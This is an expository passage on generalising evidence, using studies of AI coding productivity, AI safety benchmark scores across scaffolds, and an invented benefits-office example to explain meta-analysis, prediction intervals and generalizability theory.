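The claim "AI assistance makes programmers faster" is a harder test of the procedure, because the results published across four bodies of work range from a clear slowdown to a very large increase in output.

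*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI, and using it was optional when allowed. Tasks took longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), but the programmers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

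In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) calls the results an unreliable signal, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Since the missing people and tasks are probably those AI helps most, METR thinks the true time saving is larger than it measured.

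*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output of *pull requests* within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can inspect before it takes effect. Programmers took up AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each programmer's output with the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

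In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied people who publish code on the website GitHub. They paired each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, and counted *commits* (saved bundles of changes) and *releases* (finished versions packaged for users).

The first step of the procedure produces this comparison:

| Study | Tools | People and work | Outcome | Change with AI |
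|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 16 experienced programmers, 246 tasks in large, mature projects | Time per task | 19% longer |
| METR, second trial | AI tools of late 2025 and after, including agents such as Claude Code | 57 experienced programmers, over 800 tasks in more varied projects | Time per task | 18% shorter for returning programmers, 4% for new ones, neither clearly different from zero |
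| He and colleagues | Cursor, then Claude Code | 802 programmers at one company, all their pull requests | Pull requests per month | 46% more (main estimate) |
| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents | Over 100,000 GitHub users, public projects | Commits and releases | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |

All four studies involve "AI assistance", but "faster" has two meanings. In METR's trials it means less time on a task the programmer defined before the coin flip. In the other two studies it means more output. The measures are related, since a programmer who takes 19% longer on every task will finish about 16% fewer tasks in the same hours (1 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.84). But the number of pull requests can also rise when people work longer or split their work into smaller pieces, and Becker and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using such outcomes.

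He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people were not just splitting their work. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence that the programmers produced more code, but it does not show how valuable the code was. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, classes merged pull requests per engineer as a measure of volume, not of productivity in the strict sense.

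The time measure has weaknesses too. Some programmers in METR's second trial ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken.

Cartwright describes a general conflict between stating principles that hold in many places, which requires abstract terms such as "productivity", and making comparable measurements, which requires a specific procedure that everyone carries out in the same way. Her example is the number of exam passes at grade C or better, which anyone can count at every school but which is a poor measure of what each school added to its pupils' education. Similarly, anyone can count pull requests, but the count is a poor measure of productivity.

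The fourth step, which asks about causal routes, separates the tools. Demirer and colleagues describe software production as a chain of stages, from lines of code through commits and pull requests to releases. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, so it speeds up only the writing. A supervised agent edits several files while the programmer watches. An autonomous agent can take a task away and return a complete pull request, which still needs review. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$ and people do the same amount of work as before at the next stage, the next stage's output is multiplied by

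$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%, starting from the situation without AI. $\sigma$ measures how easily more material from the earlier stage can replace human work at the next. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. If $\theta$ is 0.5, an illustrative value, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because someone still has to decide what to keep.

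Their data show this narrowing. Supervised agents raised the number of lines written by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Part of the contrast may arise because the figure for releases covers only the minority of people who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool. But the company in He and colleagues' study had a similar bottleneck. The number of pull requests there grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review took over much of the work. It may not relieve the people who still review code, since *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that programmers at a large multinational who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up.

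The people using the tools also differ. In METR's first trial, experts already knew their code and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. At the company, managers gained the most, with their pull requests rising by about 86%. He et al. think AI may have let people who had written little code contribute more. This effect is different from speeding up experts, and it could occur even if experts gained nothing.

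The label also fails the fifth step. "Give programmers AI assistance" does not tell a company which tool to buy, which projects to use it on or whether to hire more reviewers. So the original label has to go, and three narrower ones can replace it:

- *Time that experienced open-source programmers need for tasks they chose themselves.* METR's two trials belong here. They form a series and should not be averaged, because the tools, the pay and the willingness to take part all changed between them. The shift from 19% longer to 18% shorter among returning programmers suggests that newer tools help more, though it rests on ten people.
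- *Pull requests from programmers who take up AI agents.* The 46% rise at the company and the 65% rise on GitHub belong together. The settings differ a great deal and both results are clearly positive, which supports a claim about direction. The size is less certain, since the average effect of adoption at the company ranges from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. Line counts should stay out of this group, because the same tools changed them by more than ten times as much.
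- *Software that reaches users.* Only Demirer and colleagues measured this. Besides the rise in releases, they found more new apps in online stores but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) is a borderline case for the second group. It estimates that AI raised quarterly online code contributions by 3.6%, much less than the other two studies found. It also inferred AI use from the style of Python code, whereas the other two mostly relied on records of who used which tool. The lower figure may reflect that difference in method or a smaller effect, so the study should stay separate until someone determines which.

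He and colleagues suggest another grouping, by the age of the code. At their company, AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was not statistically significant. They consider this consistent with METR's slowdown on mature projects, and Becker and colleagues also list large, complex projects among the likely causes of that slowdown. The idea that AI helps less with old code is plausible and worth testing, but these studies do not yet establish it. METR found a slowdown, while He and colleagues found a small gain that might be zero. The newer collections also used more modern technology, which could explain some of the difference.

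### The dispute over averaging unlike studies

A *meta-analysis* combines the numerical results of several studies, usually into a weighted average. Critics have long complained that it combines studies that are too different to average, and the programming studies illustrate the problem. If 19% more time per task amounts to 16% less output, and the company's programmers produced 46% more, the simple average is a gain of 15%. Neither study found a 15% gain, and that figure would mislead an expert on a mature project and the company equally.

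*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* raises the same problem for policymakers, who cannot combine findings from studies that use different definitions, outcome measures and methods of analysis. It advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about the effects of AI in general.

The usual defence is associated with Gene Glass, the American statistician who named meta-analysis in the 1970s. He replied that mixing apples and oranges is sensible for someone who wants to know about fruit. In other words, a broad question needs a broad group of studies. Suppose a government is deciding whether to pay for AI tools for 400 software teams that differ in their projects, experience and equipment. It cannot study each team, but can accept some failures if the total gain is large enough. An average over varied studies could answer its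 question, whereas studies of only expert programmers would not.

The defence depends on reporting the spread of results along with the average. In an invented example, one group of five studies finds gains of 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, and another finds changes of −20%, −5%, 10%, 25% and 40%. Both groups average a 10% gain. The government might fund the tools in either case, but the head of a single team could rely on a gain only in the first, and only if her team resembled those studied. Statistical methods can measure the spread and turn it into a prediction, but someone must first decide which results belong in the group.

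The defence seems right about broad questions, with two limits. First, the studies have to resemble the range of settings that the decision covers, and the available studies may not. If researchers mostly find willing partners in companies enthusiastic about AI, an average of their results will be too optimistic for 400 ordinary teams. He and colleagues accept that this applies to their own case, where the company set no limit on spending on AI tools, and regard their estimate as an upper bound. Second, reporting a wide spread is informative when every study measured the same thing, but a spread between minutes per task and pull requests per month partly reflects the choice of measure.

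An alternative is not to combine studies. Cartwright observes that users of official schemes for ranking evidence are generally told to follow the best study and ignore the rest. In the case of programmers, that could mean relying on METR's first trial, because it was randomised and the studies of the company and of GitHub were not. A start-up with a new project and inexperienced staff would then conclude that AI will slow it down, although Becker and colleagues warn against that inference and say small new projects may see a substantial gain.

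The US Department of Education has required somewhat more for strong evidence, namely trials in two or more typical school settings, including one similar to the user's own. But whether any two schools count as similar depends on how they are described, so a head teacher who follows this rule still has to choose the description.

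## Using varied test conditions

A trial in a second school is usually more informative than another trial in the first, which is the assumption behind rules that require trials in at least two schools. Testing in a second school can rule out explanations that a repeat in the first cannot, and the difference between the two results gives some idea of how much a third school's result might differ from either.

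In the invented case, the first benefits office to try the assistant settled 12 more cases in every 100 correctly. The assistant might produce this gain anywhere, or only in an office with an enthusiastic supervisor, a light workload or unusually simple letters. If the office repeats its trial and sees the same gain, chance becomes a less likely explanation, but the gain could still depend on any of those conditions. A gain in an office whose supervisor opposed the purchase would show that an enthusiastic supervisor isn't necessary, and a gain in a busy office would show the same about a light workload. If the busy office sees no gain, the manager learns that something about that office matters, but if it also has harder letters, she can't tell whether the cause is the workload, the letters or both.

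### Repetition and variety in numbers

Write $\sigma_b$ for the standard deviation of the assistant's true effect between offices, and $\sigma_w$ for the random error of a single trial. If researchers run $K$ trials in each of $J$ offices chosen at random, the variance of their average, as an estimate of the average effect over all such offices, is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{JK}$$

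Suppose $\sigma_b$ is 5 points and $\sigma_w$ is 2. The average of six trials in one office has a standard error of 5.1 points, while the average of one trial in each of six offices has a standard error of 2.2. A thousand trials in the one office would still leave a standard error of 5.0, because repeating trials in the same office reduces only the $\sigma_w$ term.

The same applies to test questions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that test writers often produce hundreds of prompts by rewording a few templates, and that a model tends to treat reworded prompts alike. The equivalent number of independent prompts is the total divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor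 is 3.4, so 500 prompts are equivalent to about 147 independent ones.

Repeating a test sometimes adds no information. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had AI models grade the same answers three times to measure the models' consistency. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies because an intermediate server had stored the earlier response and sent it again. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly consistent.

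### The variety-of-evidence thesis and its exceptions

In philosophy of science, the *variety-of-evidence thesis* is the claim that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more than the same amount of uniform evidence. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that the thesis can fail, using a model in which sources may be unreliable.

In a simple version of their model, a source is reliable with probability $\rho$ and then always reports the truth. Otherwise it answers at random, and gives a favourable report with probability $a$ whatever the truth is. Suppose that the manager receives two favourable reports that the assistant helps. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of receiving those reports if the assistant helps, divided by the probability of receiving them if it doesn't. If both reports come from one source, the ratio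 is

$$L_{\text{same}} = 1 + \frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)a^2}$$

and if they come from two independent sources, it is

$$L_{\text{different}} = \left(1 + \frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)a}\right)^2$$

If $\rho$ and $a$ are both 0.5, the ratio is 5 for two reports from one source and 9 for reports from two sources. A manager who started at even odds should be 83% confident in the first case and 90% in the second, which is consistent with the thesis. But if $\rho$ and $a$ are both 0.2, the ratios are 7.3 and 5.1, and she should be 88% confident with one source and 84% with two. A source that answered at random would give two favourable reports in a row only one time in 25, so getting two from the same source is evidence that it is reliable. In this model, two favourable reports are stronger evidence when they come from one source whenever the chance of a favourable report, given that the assistant does help, is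 below a half.

The exception depends on how unreliable sources behave. François Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the random answers with systematic bias, so that an unreliable source gives the same report each time. With both probabilities at 0.2, a second favourable report from the same source leaves the manager's confidence at 69%, while favourable reports from two sources still raise it to 84%. Claveau also found that the thesis needs a qualification when sources are partly independent, because greater independence does not always mean stronger support.

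Most test conditions seem better modelled as biased than as erratic. A consultant paid by the vendor will probably give a favourable report every time, and a faulty marking program will make the same mistake in every run. The exception that Bovens and Hartmann describe matters more for erratic sources, such as an instrument with inconsistent readings, where the manager may reasonably want a second reading from the same instrument before looking for another.

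### Six offices and a seventh

Each of the six offices reported that the assistant helped, but each used its own measure. Suppose the manager persuades them all to count correct settlements her way, by having a supervisor reread each file. In this invented example, the changes in the share of cases settled correctly are now +12, +9, +10, +2, −3 and +6 percentage points. The office with −3 had called its trial a success because letters went out faster, and the effect at the office with the fullest report rises from 5.1 to 6. The manager groups all six under the broad description "AI drafting with some human review" because she wants to know how much results vary when practice varies.

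The mean $\bar{d}$ is 6. The squared distances from it add up to 158, and dividing by one less than the number of offices gives a variance of 31.6, so the standard deviation $s$ is 5.62. The 95% *confidence interval*, a range for the average effect over all offices of this kind, is

$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 6 \pm 2.571 \times \frac{5.62}{\sqrt{6}}$$

or about 0.1 to 11.9. Here $n$ is the number of offices, and $t$ is a multiplier from standard tables that allows for having estimated the spread from so few.

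The average office is not the manager's concern, because she runs one office. The range she needs is a *prediction interval*, which should contain the result at a single new office:

$$\bar{d} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}} = 6 \pm 2.571 \times 5.62 \times \sqrt{1+\frac{1}{6}}$$

This runs from about −9.6 to +21.6. The 1 under the square root represents the new office's own departure from the average, and the $1/n$ represents the uncertainty about where the average is. More offices shrink only the second quantity, as the table shows for a mean and standard deviation that stay the same:

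| Offices | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 to 11.9 | −9.6 to 21.6 |
| 20 | 3.4 to 8.6 | −6.1 to 18.1 |
| 100 | 4.9 to 7.1 | −5.2 to 17.2 |

A vendor with a hundred trials could truthfully advertise an average gain of about 6 points, give or take 1, even though any particular buyer would still have a real chance of a loss. The manager needs a gain of at least 2 points (20 cases per 1,000). Based on the six results and the same assumptions, her office has about a 73% chance of reaching that.

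The calculation treats each figure as that office's exact effect, but some of the spread is sampling error from the limited number of cases each office handled. If every figure had a standard error of 3 points, the variance of the true effects would be about 22.6 instead of 31.6, and the prediction interval for the seventh office's true effect would narrow to about −7.6 to +19.6.

It also assumes that effects across offices follow a bell curve, which is hard to confirm from six results, and that the city office resembles a random draw from the population that produced the six. The last assumption is the most doubtful because the city is larger than any of the six towns. If it is false, the interval may be centred in the wrong place as well as too narrow.

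Dividing the offices into groups can widen the interval because each group contains fewer offices. If the manager used only the three offices that checked drafts against the file, $t$ would rise from 2.571 to 4.303. With the same spread, the interval would extend 28 points on each side of the mean. The smaller group gives her a narrower interval only if its standard deviation is below about 3.1 points, so splitting is worthwhile when the results of the three offices vary much less than those of all six.

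### When early sites are unrepresentative

Organisations that volunteer for early trials often differ from those that join later. Hunt Allcott (2015) found an example among American energy companies in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*. The firm Opower mailed households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours', and the companies tested these reports in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first 10 trials to predict the results of the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high.

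Companies in more environmentalist areas had adopted the programme earlier, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies had also started with households that used a lot of energy, so the effect fell when they extended the programme to others. The ten randomised trials were run in different places, and each could give a sound estimate for its own site, but they didn't include the reluctant companies and frugal households that joined later. Reweighting for the household characteristics in the data did not remove the resulting error.

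The six benefits offices may be similar to one another. If they were the first to try the assistant because their managers liked new technology, the prediction interval applies to another office whose manager does too. The city manager can ask the vendor which offices it approached, which refused, and whether any stopped a trial before reporting. Six successes are stronger evidence if the vendor approached only six offices than if it approached forty.

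Eva Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020) uses results from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme, such as cash transfers and school meals, to measure how well studies predict one another. For the typical combination of programme and outcome, inferring the sign of one study's effect from the others was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The size of the effect was harder to predict. When Vivalt used the average of the other results as the forecast, the typical error was about two and a half times that average. She also found smaller effects when governments ran programmes than when academics or charities did, so a successful pilot may have smaller effects once a government runs it routinely.

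These figures don't apply directly to software in benefits offices. Some of the disagreement in Vivalt's data is sampling noise, since two small studies of a weak effect will often have opposite signs even if the true effects are identical. Still, the figures are a useful check on the belief that programmes with the same name will have similar effects. The problem also exists in engineering. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, cite Piérard and colleagues, who concluded that ranking computer-vision methods for new kinds of image is far from solved.

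### Generalizability theory

The six-office calculation has one kind of variation, between offices, but tests usually vary in several ways at once. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational testing, divides the variation in scores among its sources. An exam result, for example, depends on the pupil, the questions and the marker, and on combinations of these, as when one marker is harsh only with untidy handwriting.

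Anand applied the theory to AI systems whose answers other AI models grade. The systems take the place of the pupils, and the grading models, or judges, take the place of the markers. The variance from each source is a *variance component*. Write $\sigma_s^2$ for the real differences between systems, $\sigma_{si}^2$ for the extent to which systems do better on different test items, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ for the extent to which judges favour different systems. With $n_i$ items and $n_j$ judges, and leaving out repeated grading of the same answer, the *generalizability coefficient* is

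$$G = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma_{rest}^2}{n_i n_j}}$$

If $G$ is 1, differences in average score reflect only differences between systems and would recur with new items and judges, while if $G$ is 0, they reflect only the particular items and judges in the test. Researchers often ask for at least 0.8. Items that are hard for every system do not lower $G$, because they affect all scores alike.

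With a single judge, adding items eventually stops helping because it does not reduce $\sigma_{sj}^2$. The coefficient cannot rise above $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2)$. Using questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, and a general 0-to-5 marking scale, Anand put this ceiling at 0.60 for a panel of nine judges and 0.798 for the six most current ones. To reach 0.8 with 30 items, a tester would need 25 judges like the nine, or five like the six. In a smaller experiment where judges chose the better of two answers, the ceiling almost disappeared and one judge was enough. How much variety a test needs therefore depends on how it asks the question and on which other judges the result should hold for.

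That last choice is between random and fixed conditions. A condition is *random* if the values in the test stand for others that the user might meet, and *fixed* if they are the only ones she cares about. If the city office will use only version 3, the version is fixed. Its caseworkers will change over the year, so she should treat those in the trial as a random sample. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats test items and prompt wording as random but judges as fixed, since researchers usually choose judges deliberately. Treating a condition as fixed makes the interval narrower, but the claim then covers only the values tested.

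Once researchers have estimated the components from a small pilot, they can use a *decision study* to calculate how precise a larger test would be. Messing ran one on 141 prompt-and-response pairs from AILuminate, a safety test, with three AI judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judging prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and grading everything eight times would reduce it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

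The advice was different for MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and so no judges. The questions produced about 80% of the variance, so a tester should first add questions, then vary the prompt when the questions run out. Asking the model each question three times wasted money and produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from the allocation that Messing's method recommended for the same budget. Testers gain most from varying whichever condition changes the result most, and a pilot can identify it.

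### Safety Under Scaffolding

A large study of AI safety scores shows how a precise average can conceal a poor basis for prediction. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models available in February 2026, each in four configurations. In the simplest, the model received the question directly. In the others, it worked inside a *scaffold*, a program that organises how a model is called and what it sees:

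- *ReAct* lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator.
- *Multi-agent* adds a second copy of the model, which criticises the first copy's answer before the first revises it.
- *Map-reduce* has the model split a question into parts, answer each separately and combine the answers.

The models answered questions from four benchmarks that measure social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests, and sycophancy. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 scored responses.

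On average, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the proportion of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2 points that Gringras had set beforehand as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when passing on parts of a question, so some of the fall may come from changes to the test rather than less safe behaviour. In a separate experiment, the same questions scored 19.6 points higher for sycophancy and 4.8 points higher for bias when they were open-ended than when they were multiple-choice. An AI judge scored the open-ended answers and a program extracted the multiple-choice ones, so these gaps include differences in scoring.

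The averages also hid opposite effects. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Overall, scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variation in responses, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But someone deploying a particular model can't assume the scaffold matters little, since DeepSeek V3.2's score on the truthfulness questions varied by 47.5 points across scaffolds.

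The confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1 is narrow because it treats the six models as fixed and accounts only for variation in the test questions. A company about to use a seventh model needs to treat the six as a random sample. Across all the benchmarks, map-reduce changed their scores by −15.5, −15.1, −6.9, −6.1, +0.8 and +0.9 points. Applying the formula for the seventh office to these figures gives a prediction interval of about −27 to +13 points for the seventh model. The calculation is rough because one model had no sycophancy data and the six weren't actually chosen at random, but it explains why Gringras asks for a separate test of every configuration.

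Gringras then asked whether one overall safety score could separate the models reliably. Gringras treated benchmarks and scaffolds as random conditions, in place of the items and judges in the formula above, and found $G = 0.251$, far below the usual 0.8. The interaction between models and benchmarks accounted for about 58.8% of the total random variance. A model that did well on one kind of safety question often did not do well on another, so its overall rank depended heavily on which kinds the test included.

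A decision study suggested that eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise $G$ only to 0.51. If all the error came from the interaction between models and benchmarks, reaching 0.8 would take about 48 benchmarks. If that many were needed, it would make more sense to report each benchmark separately than to use an overall score.

All these figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for $G$ runs from 0 (useless) to 0.879 (very good), so an overall score may be reliable, but nobody has shown that it is. The interval is wide because the study had only five models to compare, since Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy results. Even 60,000 responses reveal little about how much models in general differ when they come from so few models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave safe answers 80.5% of the time, while the other four ranged from 66.8% to 70.5%. Gringras calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing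 five models from the five, with repeats allowed. About a third of these draws leave out Opus (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the other four models differ little.

Changing the data also changed the estimate considerably. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised $G$ to 0.58, and a method that could include the sixth model gave 0.37. Independent replication would also be valuable because, as Gringras acknowledges, Opus was the main tool for building the software that ran the tests.

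### Choosing variations on purpose

The six offices varied by accident, but someone who can still choose where to test can do better by including conditions in which the effect is likely to fail. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, use the term *purposive variation* for deliberate changes to a test's population, treatment, outcome or context. The assistant's vendor might include an office with a heavy backlog, or one where many claimants write in a second language. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests other conditions to vary, warning that results from people who know AI well may not hold for people who don't, and that short artificial tasks may not resemble real work.

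Varying the test conditions is not enough if all of them are far from the target setting. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions that real people had put to chatbots. On one measure of similarity in wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real questions. Passing both sets is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. The comparison did not measure how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks, which the test writers had in mind.

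Purposive variation suits the modest question of whether an effect has the same sign everywhere, which Egami and Hartman call *sign-generalisation*. Suppose that each office's figure has a standard error of 3 points. For each office, the manager can calculate a $p$-value, the chance of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the assistant did no good there. From smallest to largest, the $p$-values are 0.00003, 0.0004, 0.0013, 0.023, 0.25 and 0.84.

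She could then test how many of the six true effects are positive. In a simple version of the test, she multiplies the $r$-th smallest $p$-value by $K-r+1$ to get a $p$-value for the claim that at least $r$ of $K$ effects are positive. For at least three offices, this gives 4 × 0.0013, or about 0.005, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. For at least four, it gives 3 × 0.023, or about 0.07, just above the threshold. So the data support a real gain in at least three of the six offices.

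To conclude that the effect will have the same sign in a new office, she must also assume that the true effect there lies between the smallest and largest true effects in the offices tested. If all six true effects were positive, the city's would be positive too. This assumption is weaker than treating the city as a random draw, and the vendor can make it more plausible by testing in a very difficult office. But one office has an estimate of −3, and the manager cannot rule out that its true effect is negative, so she cannot tell from these results whether the city's effect is positive.

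Experts are not always good at choosing the variations. *AExGym* (2024), a collection of simulated settings for testing experimental methods, includes an exercise based on microcredit trials. The task is to use results from a few sites to predict whether the effect at the other sites is positive or negative. Choosing the initial sites at random led to more correct predictions than choosing them with a standard statistical method for finding the most informative ones. The exercise tested only one such method on one dataset, so deliberate choice may still help, but the result is a reason to include a few randomly chosen offices alongside the difficult ones.

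### Fewer cases in each condition

Variety costs money. Each new office has to train its staff and set up the software, so a larger number of offices means fewer cases in each. If an office costs $c_o$ to set up and each case costs $c_c$ to check, the most precise estimate of the average effect comes from giving each office

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_o}{c_c} \times \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

cases, where $\sigma_1^2/n$ is the sampling variance of one office's result from $n$ cases.

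Suppose that setting up an office costs £5,000, each case costs £10 and the vendor has £50,000. Caseworkers settle about 80% of cases correctly, half of each office's cases use the assistant, and true effects vary between offices with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The formula recommends about 360 cases per office. The budget covers six offices with 333 cases each, which is close to that and gives the average effect a standard error of 2.7 points. The standard error would be 5.1 points with one office and 4,500 cases. With eight offices it would be 3.1 points, because set-up would take £40,000 and leave enough for only 125 cases per office.

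The design that best estimates the average gain across offices is poor for estimating the gain at any single office. With 333 cases, each office's result has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a true gain of 6 points there would be statistically significant only about 39% of the time. Gringras had far more resources but a similar problem. For one model on one benchmark, comparing two configurations on 500 questions could reliably detect only drops of about 5.8 points or more. The study could therefore measure small average effects of scaffolds more easily than it could identify which models they harmed.

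A vendor deciding whether to keep selling the assistant should probably spread the test cases widely, but an office that suspects the assistant harms a particular group of claimants may need many cases involving that group from one place. Testing too many conditions can also produce false alarms. Among 20 offices where the assistant has no effect, on average one will appear to show a gain or loss at the usual 5% threshold.

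### Cartwright's different case for diversity

So far, we have used varied evidence only to test one claim, that the assistant increases correct settlements. Cartwright (2021), in *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, argues that this use is too narrow. She recommends a mix of methods because a prediction about one place depends on many smaller claims, which differ so much that no single method could support them all. The usual reason for mixing methods is that each has different weaknesses, so agreement between them makes a single conclusion more certain.

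For the city office, these smaller claims might include the following:

- The assistant finds the right regulation for the letters that this office receives. The manager could test it on old letters.
- Caseworkers open the file before they approve a draft. The software's log would show whether they do.
- They notice when a fluent draft contains a wrong income figure. She could plant some errors and count how many they find.
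- Correcting drafts does not take time from harder cases. She could ask the staff, and compare the backlog before and after a short pilot.

A seventh trial elsewhere would add to the evidence that the assistant can help, but it would give almost no evidence about whether the city's caseworkers open the file. Cartwright proposes describing the whole process by which the cause is supposed to produce its effect in a particular place, then finding evidence for each step.

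Much of this evidence, such as interviews and local knowledge, will not look rigorous and carries less prestige than randomised trials. Cartwright writes that "Rigour is often the enemy of evidential diversity", because demanding the most rigorous methods excludes most of what one needs to know. She adds that trials often fail to establish rigorously even the average effect in their own study population, because things can go wrong after random assignment.

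Her argument is a strong reason not to make the manager wait for more trials, but a weaker reason to do without trials altogether. A manager who likes the assistant can find some encouraging evidence for every step, and she may overlook a step, such as claimants telephoning because they don't understand the new letters. The results from the six offices include the effects of overlooked steps, at least where they occurred, and the office that lost 3 points shows that a sensible plan can fail. The manager can also use these results to make a rough estimate of the gain, which she usually can't do from evidence that each step works. But the prediction interval, from −9.6 to +21.6, doesn't take into account anything known about the city. To make a better prediction, the manager has to find out how the offices that gained 9 points or more differed from the one that lost 3.

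## Finding the conditions the result depended on

Two of the six offices gained 9 and 10 points, while one lost 3. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance may exaggerate the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. The manager will learn more by working out which conditions the assistant needs in order to help, and then checking which offices had them, than by looking for features that the successful offices share and the other lacks. Any two offices differ in hundreds of ways, so she would find dozens of such features, and most would have nothing to do with the assistant.

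### What a trial averages

Cartwright writes the outcome for a single case as

$$y(u) = \beta(u)\,x(u) + w(u)$$

Here $u$ is the case and $y(u)$ is the outcome, for instance the chance, in percentage points, that the office settles the case correctly. The variable $x(u)$ is 1 if the caseworker has the assistant and 0 if not. The term $w(u)$ covers all the causes that contribute the same amount with or without the assistant, and $\beta(u)$ is the assistant's effect on that case. Support factors affect the outcome through $\beta$, which may be large if the caseworker has time to compare the draft with the file, and zero or negative if she doesn't.

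Nobody can observe $\beta(u)$, because the office handles each case either with the assistant or without it. But if a coin toss decides which cases get the assistant, the two groups have the same average $w$ and the same average $\beta$, apart from chance. The difference between their average outcomes is then

$$[E(\beta) + E(w)] - E(w) = E(\beta)$$

So a randomised trial estimates the average of $\beta$ over the cases in the trial, with the support factors as they were in that office in those months. An average of 6 could come from a gain of 6 points in every case, or from large gains in some and large losses in others. Events after random assignment can still bias the estimate. If the vendor's staff stay to help the caseworkers who have the assistant, the measured difference includes the effect of their help.

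Suppose that the office with the fullest report, which gained 6 points, sorts its results by whether caseworkers had time to check. In this invented example, they had time in 60% of cases, and in those the assistant raised correct settlements by 20 points. In the other 40% it lowered them by 15 points, because caseworkers sent fluent drafts containing wrong figures, which they would have looked up if they had written the letters themselves. The average is

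$$0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times (-15) = +6$$

If the city's caseworkers have time to check in only 20% of cases, the average becomes

$$0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times (-15) = -8$$

The software has the same effect on each type of case in both offices, but it helps one office and harms the other. If $p$ is the share of cases in which caseworkers have time to check the letter, the average effect is $35p - 15$ points. The assistant does harm if $p$ is below about 43%, and it reaches the manager's minimum gain of 2 points at about 49%. She can roughly estimate $p$ before buying anything by asking caseworkers to note for a week how often they could have spent ten minutes checking a letter.

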